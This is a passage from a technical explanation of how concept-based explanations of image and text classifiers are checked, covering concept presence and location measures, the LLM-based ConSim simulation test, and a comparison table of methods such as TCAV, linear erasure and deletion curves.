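Some errors can be found without any intervention. If a method names "horn" as the most important concept in a photograph, one can check whether the photograph shows a horn. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) turns this check into two measurements. The first is the share of the highest-ranked concepts that are present in the image, so three out of five gives 0.6. The second measures whether the part of the image that activates the concept's vector is where the concept should be.

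They tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which project a network's activations onto concept vectors and classify images using only the resulting values. In many cases even the most important concepts were missing from the bird photographs, and when a concept was present, its map often covered the whole bird. A map of the wrong region is good evidence that the concept is misnamed, but a missing concept is weaker evidence against the score because a network can use a concept's absence to classify an image, as the lesion classifier did with the colourful patch.

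Poché and colleagues test whether an explanation helps somebody predict the network's output. Their method, ConSim, uses a large language model as the predictor. First, the model reads a description of the task, with or without a list of the concepts that matter most to each class. Then it reads example texts with the network's predictions and, in some versions, the concepts behind each one. Finally, it predicts the network's output for new texts. It gets no explanations for those texts, since the concepts behind a prediction could give the answer away. The result is the share of its predictions that match the network's.

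The comparison with no explanation is needed because a simulator that classifies the texts itself will agree with an accurate network most of the time. If the network is right on 90% of the texts, a perfect classifier that knows nothing about the network scores 90%. The explanation can improve the simulator's predictions mainly on the other 10%, where the network makes mistakes.

Across four datasets, five text classifiers and several prompts, non-negative matrix factorisation was the most useful method for finding concepts. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, did better on several of the usual metrics but gave less useful concepts, which is a good reason not to choose a method by reconstruction error alone. The ranking counts how often one method beats another, not by how much. It also depends on every step in the process, including the wording of each concept's description,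 so a correct importance score can fail because the description is poor. A description that helps the simulator predict the right class may also succeed even if the network never used the concept.

These checks differ in what they change and therefore in which part of a concept score they can refute:

| Check | What changes | What stays fixed | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV and α-TCAV | The activations, by a tiny step along a concept vector | The input and the network | The logit responds to that vector |
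| Linear erasure | Everything a linear classifier can read about the concept in one layer | The layers above, and whatever only a nonlinear classifier can read | The network uses the information that the classifier reads |
| Hide and Seek | The image region that matches the concept | The rest of the image and the network | The output depends on what is in that region |
| Rewritten texts and inserted artefacts | The concept, as far as the edit is clean | The rest of the input and the network | The score predicts the effect of the concept |
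| Deletion curve | The concepts in a layer, highest score first | The concepts not yet removed | The scores put the concepts in the right order |
| Presence and location | Nothing | The input and the network | The concept's name matches what its vector detects |
| ConSim | The explanation that a simulator reads | The texts, the network and the simulator | The explanation helps someone predict the network's output |
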